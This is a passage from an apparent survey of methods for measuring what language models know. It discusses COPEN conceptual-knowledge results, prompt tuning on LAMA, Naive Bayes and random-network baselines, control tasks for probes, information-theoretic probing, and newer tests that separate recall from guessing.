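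Linear probes scored below zero-shot on similarity for five of the six base models. Peng and colleagues attribute this to shallow correlations, but the re-split is evidence against that explanation, because when training and test shared kinds, RoBERTa's probe gained 0.3 points and T5's did slightly worse. More likely, a linear classifier can't extract the answer from a frozen model when the task takes this form. T5's probe, for example, had to produce the letter of the right option out of 21, and it stayed at chance at every model size.

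### Does a larger model know more?

The T5 results show why Peng and colleagues were unsure whether larger models score better after fine-tuning because of prior knowledge. Each cell again gives the zero-shot, linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy in percent, and the zero-shot accuracy uses each model's best scoring rule.

| T5 version | Similarity | Single statements | Concept in context |
|---|---|---|---|
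| Small | 11.6 / 4.8 / 11.5 | 53.2 / 66.6 / 71.9 | 40.1 / 25.6 / 44.3 |
| Base | 15.2 / 4.9 / 27.9 | 55.9 / 66.9 / 72.5 | 42.3 / 24.7 / 53.2 |
| Large | 20.9 / 4.8 / 32.3 | 52.4 / 69.3 / 73.7 | 42.6 / 24.6 / 55.5 |
| 3 billion (BitFit) | 19.2 / 5.0 / 41.2 | 49.4 / 69.5 / 76.4 | 47.0 / 27.0 / 57.5 |
| 11 billion (BitFit) | 24.8 / 4.7 / 43.7 | 49.9 / 66.6 / 78.6 | 41.3 / 26.0 / 57.3 |

On single statements, fine-tuned accuracy rose with each increase in model size, while zero-shot accuracy stayed near chance and the linear probe scored the same on the largest model as on the smallest. We can't tell from these numbers alone whether the 11-billion-parameter model knew more properties than the smallest one or learned more from the same 3,274 examples. The larger models were also trained with a different method, which makes the comparison harder still.

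The pattern is weaker in the other families. From the small to the large version of BERT, the similarity score rose by 7.3 points zero-shot and 11.5 points fine-tuned. The large BERT's zero-shot score of 22.3% was also higher than the small one's fine-tuned score of 18.0%, so the large model knew more, provided that fine-tuning brought out what the small one knew.

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful about assuming that larger models simply learn more from any given set of examples. They invented eight entities with nonsense names and grouped them in a tree, so that entities on the same branch had more properties in common. Then they mixed sentences about these properties, but none describing the tree, into the pretraining text of models from two families, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

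One further property, *P*, appeared with a single entity and never with its closest neighbour, *E*. Other properties, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on, each appeared with one entity outside that pair. If the model has learned the grouping, it should find *P* more probable for *E* than the others. The measure is

advantage = log *p*(*P* | *E*) − average of log *p*(*Cᵢ* | *E*),

averaged over several sentence templates. It became clearly positive during training. When the researchers left out the shared properties, so that nothing in the text indicated which entities belonged together, the difference disappeared. A model can therefore learn a grouping from its training text and use it to extend a property to something it has never seen with that property.

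With the same amount of data, however, the advantage was smaller in larger models. They memorised the individual facts faster, and Sobotka and colleagues suggest that this left them with less need to learn the grouping. The same model also learned the grouping better if it had more ordinary pretraining first. This experiment used next-word prediction on invented words, so we can't infer from it what happened when T5 trained on labelled COPEN items. But it does mean we shouldn't assume that larger models score higher after fine-tuning because they learn more during it, just as we shouldn't assume that they score higher because they knew more beforehand.

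### Which of the paper's conclusions hold up

Peng and colleagues mainly conclude that the models of 2022 lacked much of the conceptual knowledge that people have. This conclusion isn't threatened if fine-tuned accuracy overstates what the models knew, but it would be if fine-tuning failed to reveal some of their knowledge or destroyed it. The 11-billion-parameter T5 could have matched people on similarity or concept in context only if fine-tuning had lost almost half of the answers the model knew. That seems unlikely, though the failed runs of the small T5 show that a bad run can do this much damage. The conclusion is less secure for properties, because on single statements a loss of 31% would be enough, about as much as Gekhman and colleagues found for answers that a model gave only some of the time.

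They also conclude that no type of pretraining has a special advantage, because the six models score about equally well after fine-tuning. Similar scores can't establish this, since the models may have gained different amounts from fine-tuning. The zero-shot scores on similarity suggest that the type of pretraining does matter, with BERT at 20.3% and GPT-2 at 7.9%, although some of that difference could come from how well the question suits each model.

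The claim that models hardly grasp how properties pass down a hierarchy is better supported. The chance rate of 7.2% implies that chains average a little under four statements. A model that judged each statement separately, with 70% accuracy and independent errors, would get about a quarter of the chains right. The fine-tuned models got between 17% and 23% right, so they show no sign of using one answer to work out the next. People got many more whole chains right than their accuracy on single statements would predict if they judged each one separately.

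Most of the fine-tuned models' mistakes on single statements were false statements accepted as true, though the share was 78% for BERT and only 53% for GPT-Neo. The researchers attribute these mistakes to word co-occurrence in pretraining, because the models accepted more false statements when Wikipedia contained a passage with similar words. The link to Wikipedia is reasonable evidence, but the overall share of false acceptances could also reflect how many true statements the models saw in fine-tuning, so it isn't a reliable measure of the effect of pretraining.

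In contrast, the error analysis for concept in context uses zero-shot answers, so the fine-tuned ceiling doesn't affect it. When an entity belonged to several chains, BERT chose the right chain but the wrong level in 71% of its errors. Most of the models' wrong answers were the same ones they would have given without a sentence.

### Later models on COPEN

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested newer models on COPEN's three tasks as part of *KoLA*, a broader benchmark. The models saw up to five worked examples in the prompt and were not trained on COPEN. Accuracies are in percent.

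| | Similarity | Single statements | Concept in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion, trained on COPEN | 43.7 | 78.6 | 57.3 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | 39 | 75 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 21 | 79 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 77 | 59 |
| People | 79.5 | 91.4 | 85.6 |

Yu and colleagues used only 100 test items per task, so each of their scores could easily be off by several points. Still, FLAN-T5, which Google made by training a version of T5 on a wide range of instructions, came close to the fine-tuned T5 without COPEN's thousands of examples. This suggests that most of the fine-tuned score doesn't depend on anything particular to those examples. But FLAN-T5 may also have learned something about kinds from the instructions, so its score doesn't measure pretrained knowledge either.

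The flat scores on single statements are harder to explain. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5-turbo or the fine-tuned T5, even though it was far more capable than T5 in most other ways. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the questions. One sample item asks which kind best fits Winchester Speedway in a sentence about a stock-car driver. The expected answer is "Racecourse", although "RaceTrack" is also an option and seems to fit at least as well. Another asks for a judgment on the odd statement "Specieses have a cellulose wall and other polysaccharides". *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that tests based on an existing hierarchy may underestimate models, which can form concepts that don't match it.

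Several other scores reflect the format of the test more than knowledge. J2-Jumbo-Instruct, a commercial model, got 13% on the true-or-false statements, far below chance, and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA produced too few usable answers to be scored on any of the three tasks. *NeuroComparatives* (2023) reports 40.9% for a later version of GPT-3.5-turbo on concept in context with no worked examples, compared with the 57% that Yu and colleagues found with up to five examples. The same paper raised the largest GPT-2's similarity score from 11.7% to 13.3% without any training, by changing the prompts and how an answer was chosen.

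### Other tests of conceptual knowledge

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used other tests, on models that have since been overtaken. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) tests models on the properties of combined concepts, which may lose a property of one of their parts or gain a new one. GPT-4o was right 82.6% of the time about whether a combination had a given property. It scored 56.4% at classifying the property as new, inherited, cancelled or unrelated, compared with 81% for people.

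*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested similarity by measuring how well the representations in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model predict which of three things people will pick as the odd one out. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations in the prompt and levelled off at about 52% after 48, compared with 33% for guessing. The predictions were least accurate when people had based their choice on colour or texture.

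The hierarchy of kinds seems easier to find inside models than COPEN's linear probes suggest. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used linear maps to recover the broader kind from a model's representation of a narrower one, with accuracies of roughly 50% to 90% across four models and several subject areas. The largest model, Qwen3 14B, was not the best overall, and two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did relatively well, which is another reason not to expect conceptual structure to improve steadily with size.

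A model's score on one kind of question may also be a poor guide to its score on another. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and it correctly judged whether an example fitted the concept only about 72% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions can establish a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, but that models may misunderstand them in other ways.

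*Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) found closer agreement between two ways of testing. It had models play a game in which they must describe and tell apart related concepts, and their win rates correlated strongly (0.89) with their scores on ordinary questions. The two findings are compatible because the models that answer more questions correctly can also win more games, even if each of them often fails to apply a concept it can define.

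## How training examples give away facts they do not contain

Knowledge about a kind of thing carries over from one case to another, so we would expect COPEN's training items to help with its test items. Training examples can also give away facts about individuals. Zhong and colleagues found in 2021 that, for many kinds of fact, training on facts about some individuals helped a model predict facts about others, even when the training left all of the model's parameters unchanged. A researcher who trains on some people and tests on others therefore can't assume that the test measures only what the model already knew, even though learning that Dante was born in Florence seems to reveal nothing about where John Donne was born.

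### Tuning a prompt on separate facts

The experiments used the largest part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts from Wikidata about 41 relations, such as place of birth and manufacturer, with at most 1,000 facts per relation. The model has to rank the word missing from each handwritten template above every other word in a fixed vocabulary. LAMA's score is the average of the accuracies on the 41 relations. LAMA has no training items, so researchers who want to find better prompts collect other facts about the same relations from Wikidata and leave out any that appear in the test.

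In LPAQA, Jiang and colleagues used such facts to choose among ordinary phrases. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, can produce prompts that don't make sense. It puts five words between the subject and the blank, then repeatedly replaces one of them with the word it estimates will most increase the probability of the right answers in training. One of its prompts for citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

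Zhong and colleagues went further with OptiPrompt, which does without words. A language model converts each word of its input into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT, before doing anything else with it. OptiPrompt places a few vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ around the subject *s* and adjusts their numbers to minimise

loss = −average of log *P*(*o* | *s*, *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ),

where *o* is the right answer and the average is over 800 training facts for the relation. With five vectors, the method adjusts 3,840 numbers per relation and leaves BERT's 110 million parameters as they were.

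The smaller BERT scored 31.1% on LAMA with the handwritten prompts, 34.1% with LPAQA, 42.2% with AutoPrompt and 48.6% with OptiPrompt. If each score were a lower bound on what BERT knows, BERT would know at least 17.5 points more of LAMA than its score with the handwritten prompts.

### Predicting facts without a language model

To find out how much the training facts reveal about other facts, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple models to them. One always gives the most common training answer for the relation, and it gets 17.3% of LAMA right because some answers are much more common than others. French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native languages, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, attribute the Antarctica figure to the way LAMA samples Wikidata, which contains many obscure islands near Antarctica.

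The other model, a Naive Bayes classifier, also counts the words in the subject's name. For a subject with words *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, it picks the answer *o* with the highest value of

*P*(*o*) × *P*(*w*₁ | *o*) × *P*(*w*₂ | *o*) × …

Here *P*(*o*) is the answer's share of the training facts, and *P*(*w* | *o*) is how often the word *w* appears in the names of subjects with that answer. This classifier gets 24.6% of LAMA right, even though it was not trained on any sentences and its only information about a subject is the subject's name.

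On some relations the classifier does far better. It gets 62.0% of manufacturers right, compared with 8.9% for the most common answer. The training facts don't say who makes the Chevrolet Impala, but they include other cars with "Chevrolet" in their names, all made by Chevrolet. On the relation "member of", counting words raises accuracy from 2.2% to 59.6%. The classifier learns that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, so it gets the Ghana Football Association right. It gets only 0.3% of capitals right, where each answer belongs to a single subject.

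### Training a network that knows nothing

These counts show that the information is there, but not that a tuned prompt can use it. To test this, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers, which erases everything it learned in pretraining. They then tuned prompts for this random network and, separately, fine-tuned it on the same facts. In a milder version, they randomised only the word vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent.

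| Relation | Pretrained, handwritten prompt | Pretrained, OptiPrompt | All random, OptiPrompt | All random, fine-tuned | Random word vectors, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 41 | 31.1 | 48.6 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| Manufacturer | 85.5 | 87.3 | 8.9 | 70.2 | 80.0 |
| Member of | 67.1 | 64.0 | 2.2 | 56.4 | 60.4 |
| Named after | 61.4 | 73.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50.8 |
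| Citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

OptiPrompt can get a network with random weights, which contains no facts, to answer about a sixth of LAMA's questions correctly. Nearly all of these correct answers come from finding vectors that make the network give the most common answer to every question. Occasionally the vectors make the answers vary with the question. For instance, when asked what language a person speaks, the random network answers "English" for some people and "French" for others.

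AutoPrompt gets nothing right with the fully random network, but its prompts for the pretrained BERT can still pick up answers from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues found that six of these prompts make BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One, which contains the words "explorers voting municipal", makes BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position someone held. A random network is hard to tune, so a method's score on it can understate how much the method takes from the training facts with a pretrained model.

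Even LPAQA's readable phrases have this problem. On the same relation, LPAQA adds the word "a" to the handwritten phrase "has the position of". This raises the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although "bishop" is right only 27.3% of the time.

The Dante example is much sounder than the assumption it was meant to illustrate. Tuning did not improve accuracy on places of birth, and the training facts alone yield about 6%, presumably from guessing large cities. Whether one fact gives away another depends on the relation, so a researcher can't assume that all facts about individuals are equally unlikely to do so.

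### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy facts, which the Naive Bayes classifier or at least one of the two fine-tuned random networks got right, and hard facts, which all three got wrong.

| Facts | Number | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10,546 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 23,493 | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |

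AutoPrompt's advantage over the handwritten prompts shrinks from 26.7 points to 2.4 on the hard facts, but OptiPrompt is still 8.7 points ahead. Since three models failed to get these answers from the training facts, the natural explanation is that BERT had already learned some of them in pretraining and OptiPrompt retrieved them. For example, BERT predicts that the politician Francis Hagerup worked in London when given the handwritten prompt or LPAQA's, in Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's, and correctly in Oslo with OptiPrompt's.

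This is decent evidence of recall, but Zhong and colleagues caution that BERT may have other ways to predict the hard facts from the training data. For example, it may have learned from pretraining that Hagerup is a Norwegian name, and from the tuning facts that a capital city is usually a good answer. Combining the two, it would answer "Oslo" without having learned anything else about Hagerup. A random network hasn't learned which names are Norwegian, so it can't make this inference, and the fact ends up in the hard group.

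Citizenship, religion, continent and genre are only four of the 41 relations, but together they account for about 46% of the improvement on hard facts. In all four, the handwritten prompt gets 3% or less of the hard facts right, which suggests that the prompt is at fault. The citizenship prompt leaves a gap before the word "citizen". For the Norwegian Jens Evensen, BERT fills it with "Danish", which is grammatical, but the answer in LAMA is "Norway". The continent prompt in effect asks where Snowdon is, and BERT answers "Wales" instead of naming a continent. Once BERT has been tuned to name a country or a continent, it can get credit for what it knows. But it will also guess right more often, because there are few continents to choose from.

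BERT may have already known some of the easy facts before tuning, since it got 41.5% of them right with handwritten prompts and no training. Throwing out the easy facts would remove a lot of real knowledge along with the answers that tuning supplied, so OptiPrompt's 33.0% on the hard facts isn't an estimate of how much of LAMA as a whole BERT knows.

### What the examples can teach

A model can learn several things from training facts, and the LAMA results make it possible to tell them apart. Some matter more than others, and each needs a different remedy.

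The simplest thing training examples can give away is how often each answer occurs. Jiang and colleagues had already suggested correcting for this by calculating accuracy separately for each possible answer and then averaging. Always giving the test's most common answer scores 22.0% by the usual method but only 2.2% by theirs. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead balanced the answers by building a version of LAMA in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. The larger BERT's accuracy with handwritten prompts fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers for each relation made up 52% of its responses, although the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the questions. Some of the drop may come from the rarer answers that balancing brings in, which BERT is less likely to know.

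Cao and colleagues used no training for that comparison, so BERT's preference for certain answers must have come from pretraining. A model can therefore guess from frequencies before any tuning. Tuning adds information about which guesses score well on this test.

Balancing the answers does not remove word cues, because "Chevrolet" in a car's name reveals its manufacturer however many other manufacturers the test includes. One remedy is to remove subjects with revealing names, which lowers accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 21.8% with handwritten prompts and from 48.6% to 38.4% with OptiPrompt. BEAR, a test of 7,731 facts by Wiland and colleagues, has equally frequent answers and also excludes subjects such as the Apple Watch, whose name reveals its maker. It presents the candidate answers as complete sentences and checks whether the model assigns the true one the highest probability, so the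 model needs no tuning to learn the form of the answer.

A general rule can work even for words that never appeared in training. In LAMA, Milwaukee Mitchell International Airport is named after Milwaukee, and an edible mushroom is a kind of mushroom, so a model that learns to copy part of the subject's name will get many such questions right. The Naive Bayes classifier can't learn this rule by counting words, and it predicts that the airport is named after "Peter". The fully random network doesn't learn it either, scoring 1.6% on "named after" when fine-tuned. But the network with random word vectors reaches 50.8%, probably because its other layers kept an ability to copy words from pretraining and fine-tuning taught it when to use that ability. If so, these answers required both pretraining and the training facts.

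Examples can also show a model what form the answer should take, such as a country instead of a nationality. Cao and colleagues isolated this effect by putting ten solved examples before each question, none of them with the right answer to that question. BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. The examples taught BERT what type of word to give, such as a city, but not which word of that type was right. Among words of the same type, the right answer's rank improved for 33% of questions, stayed the same for 35% and got worse for 31%.

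### When a lower bound stops being one

Petroni and colleagues could call LAMA scores a lower bound because a poor prompt can make a model miss facts it knows, and their handwritten prompts were not tuned on labelled facts. A score is a lower bound if the model misses at least as many answers it knows as it gets right without knowing them. With handwritten prompts, the model can get answers right without knowing them only by guessing. Tuning is meant to reduce the number of known answers the model misses, but it can also increase the number it gets right without knowing them, so the score may exceed what the model knew before tuning.

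Cao and colleagues think this explains most of the progress from better prompts. They ran each prompt with no subject filled in and compared the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of right answers in LAMA. The closer the match, the more accurate the prompt. Some of the highest-scoring prompts don't express the relation being tested. For the place where someone worked, "was born in" scored 40.3%, while the handwritten "used to work in" scored 11.0%. For citizenship, "returned to" scored 43.6%, while the handwritten prompt scored 0%.

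Their conclusion is probably too strong. A prompt that makes BERT name countries will match the distribution of right answers better than one that makes it name nationalities, which is a legitimate improvement. OptiPrompt's gain on hard facts also suggests that better prompts reveal some knowledge. But choosing prompts by their accuracy on labelled facts can favour prompts that help the model guess, as well as those that ask the question better, so Jiang and colleagues' increase from 31.1% to 39.6% is less secure as a lower bound than it first appeared.

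Tuning a prompt can also lose correct answers. On the relation "capital of", accuracy fell from 73.8% with the handwritten prompt to 56.7% with OptiPrompt. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt led BERT to put Snowdon in Antarctica and to name IBM, the most common manufacturer in the training examples, as the maker of a Sony games console. Because a tuned prompt can miss answers the model knows and supply answers it doesn't know in the same test, its score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the model's knowledge.

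Fine-tuning can do more than a prompt with a few thousand adjustable numbers, because it adjusts all 110 million parameters. On manufacturers, the random network scored 8.9% with OptiPrompt and 70.2% after fine-tuning. The prompt's vectors are the same for every subject, so it is hard to make a random network treat a Chevrolet differently from a BMW, while fine-tuning can change how the network processes each word. The difference is much smaller on average. When Zhong and colleagues compared several models on a reduced version of LAMA, the random BERT scored just under 20% with either method.

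In the same comparison, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between two models. With handwritten prompts, the larger BERT scored 32.2% and RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook, scored 23.6%. After fine-tuning, they scored 54.9% and 52.3%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may be better at exploiting the training facts, since its random version scored 21.4% after fine-tuning, compared with 19.6% for BERT's. That difference of about two points is too small to explain why the gap shrank by six. RoBERTa may also have known facts that the handwritten prompts did not bring out.

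### Guessing and recall in newer tests

Even a model with no training on a test can give the right answer without knowing the fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the example of a model that gives Sweden as Astrid Lindgren's birthplace. It may know this about Lindgren, or it may assume that people with Swedish-sounding names come from Sweden. To study such assumptions, they invented people and asked about them in several wordings. GPT-2 XL gives Japan as Hirashima Hideyoshi's country of citizenship. It gives Canada as Balo Windhair's, apparently because the wording favours Canada whoever the subject is.

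They then examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. For 510 of them, the model could have guessed the answer from the subject's name or the wording, though it may also know some of these facts.

Many recent studies count a fact as known only if the model gets it right repeatedly. *When to Trust Context* (2025) samples 32 answers to each question and calls a fact "highly known" if at least 85% of them are right. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) requires correct answers to both a question and an independent paraphrase. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, give some support for using several wordings. On the BEAR facts, the smaller BERT's confidence differed from its accuracy by 45 percentage points on average with one wording, and by 22 when they averaged its confidence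 in the chosen answer over five wordings. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the difference fell from 9 points to 5.

Repetition filters out lucky guesses, but it is much less effective against an assumption the model makes every time. GPT-2 XL identified Serok Nuvrome, another invented person, as a citizen of Ukraine in six different wordings. If Nuvrome had been a real Ukrainian, the model would have seemed to know it.

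A comparison with invented subjects deals with this problem more directly. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) studies whether models answer from memory when a text doesn't contain the information they need. It pairs each public figure's name with made-up control names, measures how often the model gives the figure's true details for the real name, and subtracts how often it does so for the controls. The difference should come from memory of the person, provided the control names suggest the same nationality, gender and so on. The control names must also not be too similar to the real name, because the three models in the study reliably treated slightly misspelled names as referring to the real figures.

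A guessing rate is harder to establish for questions of many kinds. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) had six frontier models answer questions about documents without seeing them. It assumes that guessing gets half of the yes-or-no and two-option questions right, and counts every other correct answer as memorised. The models did better than 50% on the two-option questions, so they must have known some of the answers or had good grounds for guessing. However, the method would also count a correct answer to an open question as memorised if the model had worked it out from a name.

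*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) studies facts that models know but fail to produce, which would make a lower bound on what they know too low. It tests 2,150 facts with ten questions each. Some questions check whether the model can complete a fact in a context like the one where the fact probably appeared in pretraining, and others check whether it can recall or recognise the fact. The models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts when they had to answer without reasoning first.

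In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. For answers at least two tokens long, they gave the model the first token (a word or part of one) of the right answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Sok and colleagues point out that a corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact, since the first token carries information about the answer. The first few letters of a city's name, for instance, rule out most other cities.

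They therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, even when these were not among their top candidates. Information in the cue can't easily explain this difference, because both beginnings narrow down the answer. Most of the errors that the cue corrected also disappeared in at least some attempts when the models had no hint but reasoned before answering. This is better evidence of recall than a rise in accuracy after training, because the models produced these answers without any labelled facts.

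## Control experiments with random answers and untrained models

Researchers can estimate how much training examples contribute to a score by repeating the experiment so that the model's pretrained knowledge can't help. They can replace the right answers with random ones, which pretraining can't have taught, or replace the pretrained network with one that has random parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did on LAMA. Both methods come from work on probes. They can show that training examples give away answers, but we can't find what the model knew by simply subtracting a control score from the fine-tuned score.

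### A random tag for every word

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-labelled English sentences, uses 45 such tags. Probes can predict these tags from a language model's representations with high accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe finds the tags in the representations or learns them from the labelled sentences used to train it.

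They built a control task out of the same sentences. First, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in real text. "Dog" might become a preposition and "ran" an adjective. Each word then kept its random tag wherever it appeared, in training and in test. Finally, they trained a new probe of the same design on these labels. The model can't have learned the random tags in pretraining, so the probe has to learn which tag goes with which word. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the probe's selectivity:

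selectivity = accuracy on real tags − accuracy on random tags.

The model was ELMo, a language model from 2018, and the probes trained on about 40,000 sentences. Accuracies are in percent.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

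The three probes score about the same on the real tags. But the network with 1,000 hidden units can also learn arbitrary tags for words almost perfectly. It could therefore have scored well on the real tags even if ELMo's representations did little more than identify each word, since most words usually take the same tag. The linear probe learns arbitrary tags less well, but its 71.2% accuracy on them is still far above chance. This weakens the argument that a linear probe is too simple to learn a task by itself, at least for tests whose training and test items share words.

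The probes did even worse on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, according to a randomly chosen rule. The network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was slightly negative.

Selectivity is useful for choosing a probe, but it doesn't measure how much of a score comes from pretraining. If the linear probe on ELMo predicted every real tag correctly, it could still learn 71.2% of the random tags, so its selectivity would be 28.8 points, barely more than its actual selectivity. Selectivity can also be negative for a model that has learned something relevant. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) followed two Pythia models through pretraining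 and measured selectivity on two aspects of grammatical structure. Both selectivity scores rose steadily during training but were negative at every stage, because a word's identity was easier to read from the representations than its place in the sentence.

The control task also doesn't measure how much a probe can learn by generalising. With real tags, a probe might learn from its examples that words ending in "-ly" tend to be adverbs and apply that pattern to new words, but random tags have no patterns to learn. Control accuracy therefore estimates only how much a probe can memorise, while generalising is the bigger worry for a test like COPEN.

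### Does a representation contain more than the sentence?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the model's representation of it and *T* the tag of one of its words. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*) is the amount by which knowing *R* reduces our uncertainty about *T*. The model computes *R* from *S*, and no computation can add information about *T* that *S* lacked, so

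*I*(*T*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *S*).

Now suppose that no two sentences have exactly the same representation. An exact match is extremely unlikely, since a representation consists of hundreds of numbers. Someone with enough computing power could then work out the sentence from its representation, so *R* must contain at least as much information about the tag as *S* does, which makes the two quantities equal.

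On this view, BERT's representations contain exactly as much grammatical information as the sentences themselves. Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between a representation encoding a task and a probe learning it a "false dichotomy". They recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information.

The proof is sound, but it applies equally to a network with random parameters if it also gives every sentence its own representation. Information measured this way therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned English from one that has learned nothing. A researcher who asks what a model knows wants to find out how easily the answer can be extracted from it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but they don't offer one.

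Defining pretrained knowledge as what a model could answer if asked in the best possible way runs into the same difficulty. If the best way of asking can include unlimited further computation on the model's representations, even an untrained network would "know" everything that follows from the wording of the question. So the definition only makes sense if we limit how much the method of asking may add.

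Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training set and gives the most common tag to any new word. Preferring selective probes therefore means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. This objection seems weaker to the extent that we want to know about the model, because a probe that memorises vocabulary tells us nothing about whether the model had already learned it in pretraining.

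Pimentel and colleagues compared, in 11 languages, a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. They trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. BERT's representations gave more information about parts of speech than fastText's in only five languages, and slightly less in the other six. Under their theory, BERT's can't give less, and they attribute the discrepancy to limited training data. So even their best probes were far from extracting all the information, which is a good reason to care about how easy it is to extract.

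The small difference between BERT and fastText is also weak evidence about the value of pretraining, because fastText learns its word representations from large amounts of text too. Compared with representations learned only from the labelled sentences, BERT removed an additional 7% to 31% of the total uncertainty about the tags, depending on the language.

### Pretrained models learn random answers more easily

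If a control task isolated the probe's own learning, as it is supposed to, the probe would learn the random answers equally well from any network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this with the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and a copy with its parameters replaced by random numbers.

One experiment compared how well a linear probe, a small neural network and a tuned prefix learned to predict parts of speech and, separately, a random tag for each distinct word. The tuned prefix works much like OptiPrompt but puts its adjustable vectors in front of the input. Accuracies are in percent.

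| Method | Pretrained: real tags | Pretrained: random tags | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Small neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.6 | 6.6 | 12.6 | 6.6 |

All three methods learned the random tags better from the pretrained GPT-2 than from the untrained one. With the prefix, accuracy was almost ten times as high. Pretraining can't have taught GPT-2 the random tags, but it did make them easier to learn, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as on the probe.

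The two kinds of control also rank the methods differently. The prefix has the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model, 19.8 points, which suggests that it learns the most by itself. On the untrained model, it does little better than always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least. Li and colleagues favour the second interpretation. But the prefix learned most of an arbitrary list of tags on the pretrained GPT-2, so its failure on the untrained network can't show that it learns little on a pretrained one. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix works by steering computations a model has already learned, and that an untrained network has only random computations to steer.

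### Why subtracting an untrained model's score does not work

The untrained-model baseline is the score of a network with the same design and training but random starting parameters. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that this score can be surprisingly high. They trained small neural networks to predict grammatical tags from the fixed representations of language models. With all the labelled data, an untrained network came within 3 percentage points of the best language model on part-of-speech tags, and within 8 points on a more detailed set of 1,327 tags.

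With 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network was less accurate than a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, while the best language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the detailed tags. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough labelled data, the probe could work out neighbouring words from the untrained representations and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify neighbouring words, and the untrained network beat every trained one. The comparison between pretrained and untrained networks can therefore depend heavily on how much labelled data the probe is trained on.

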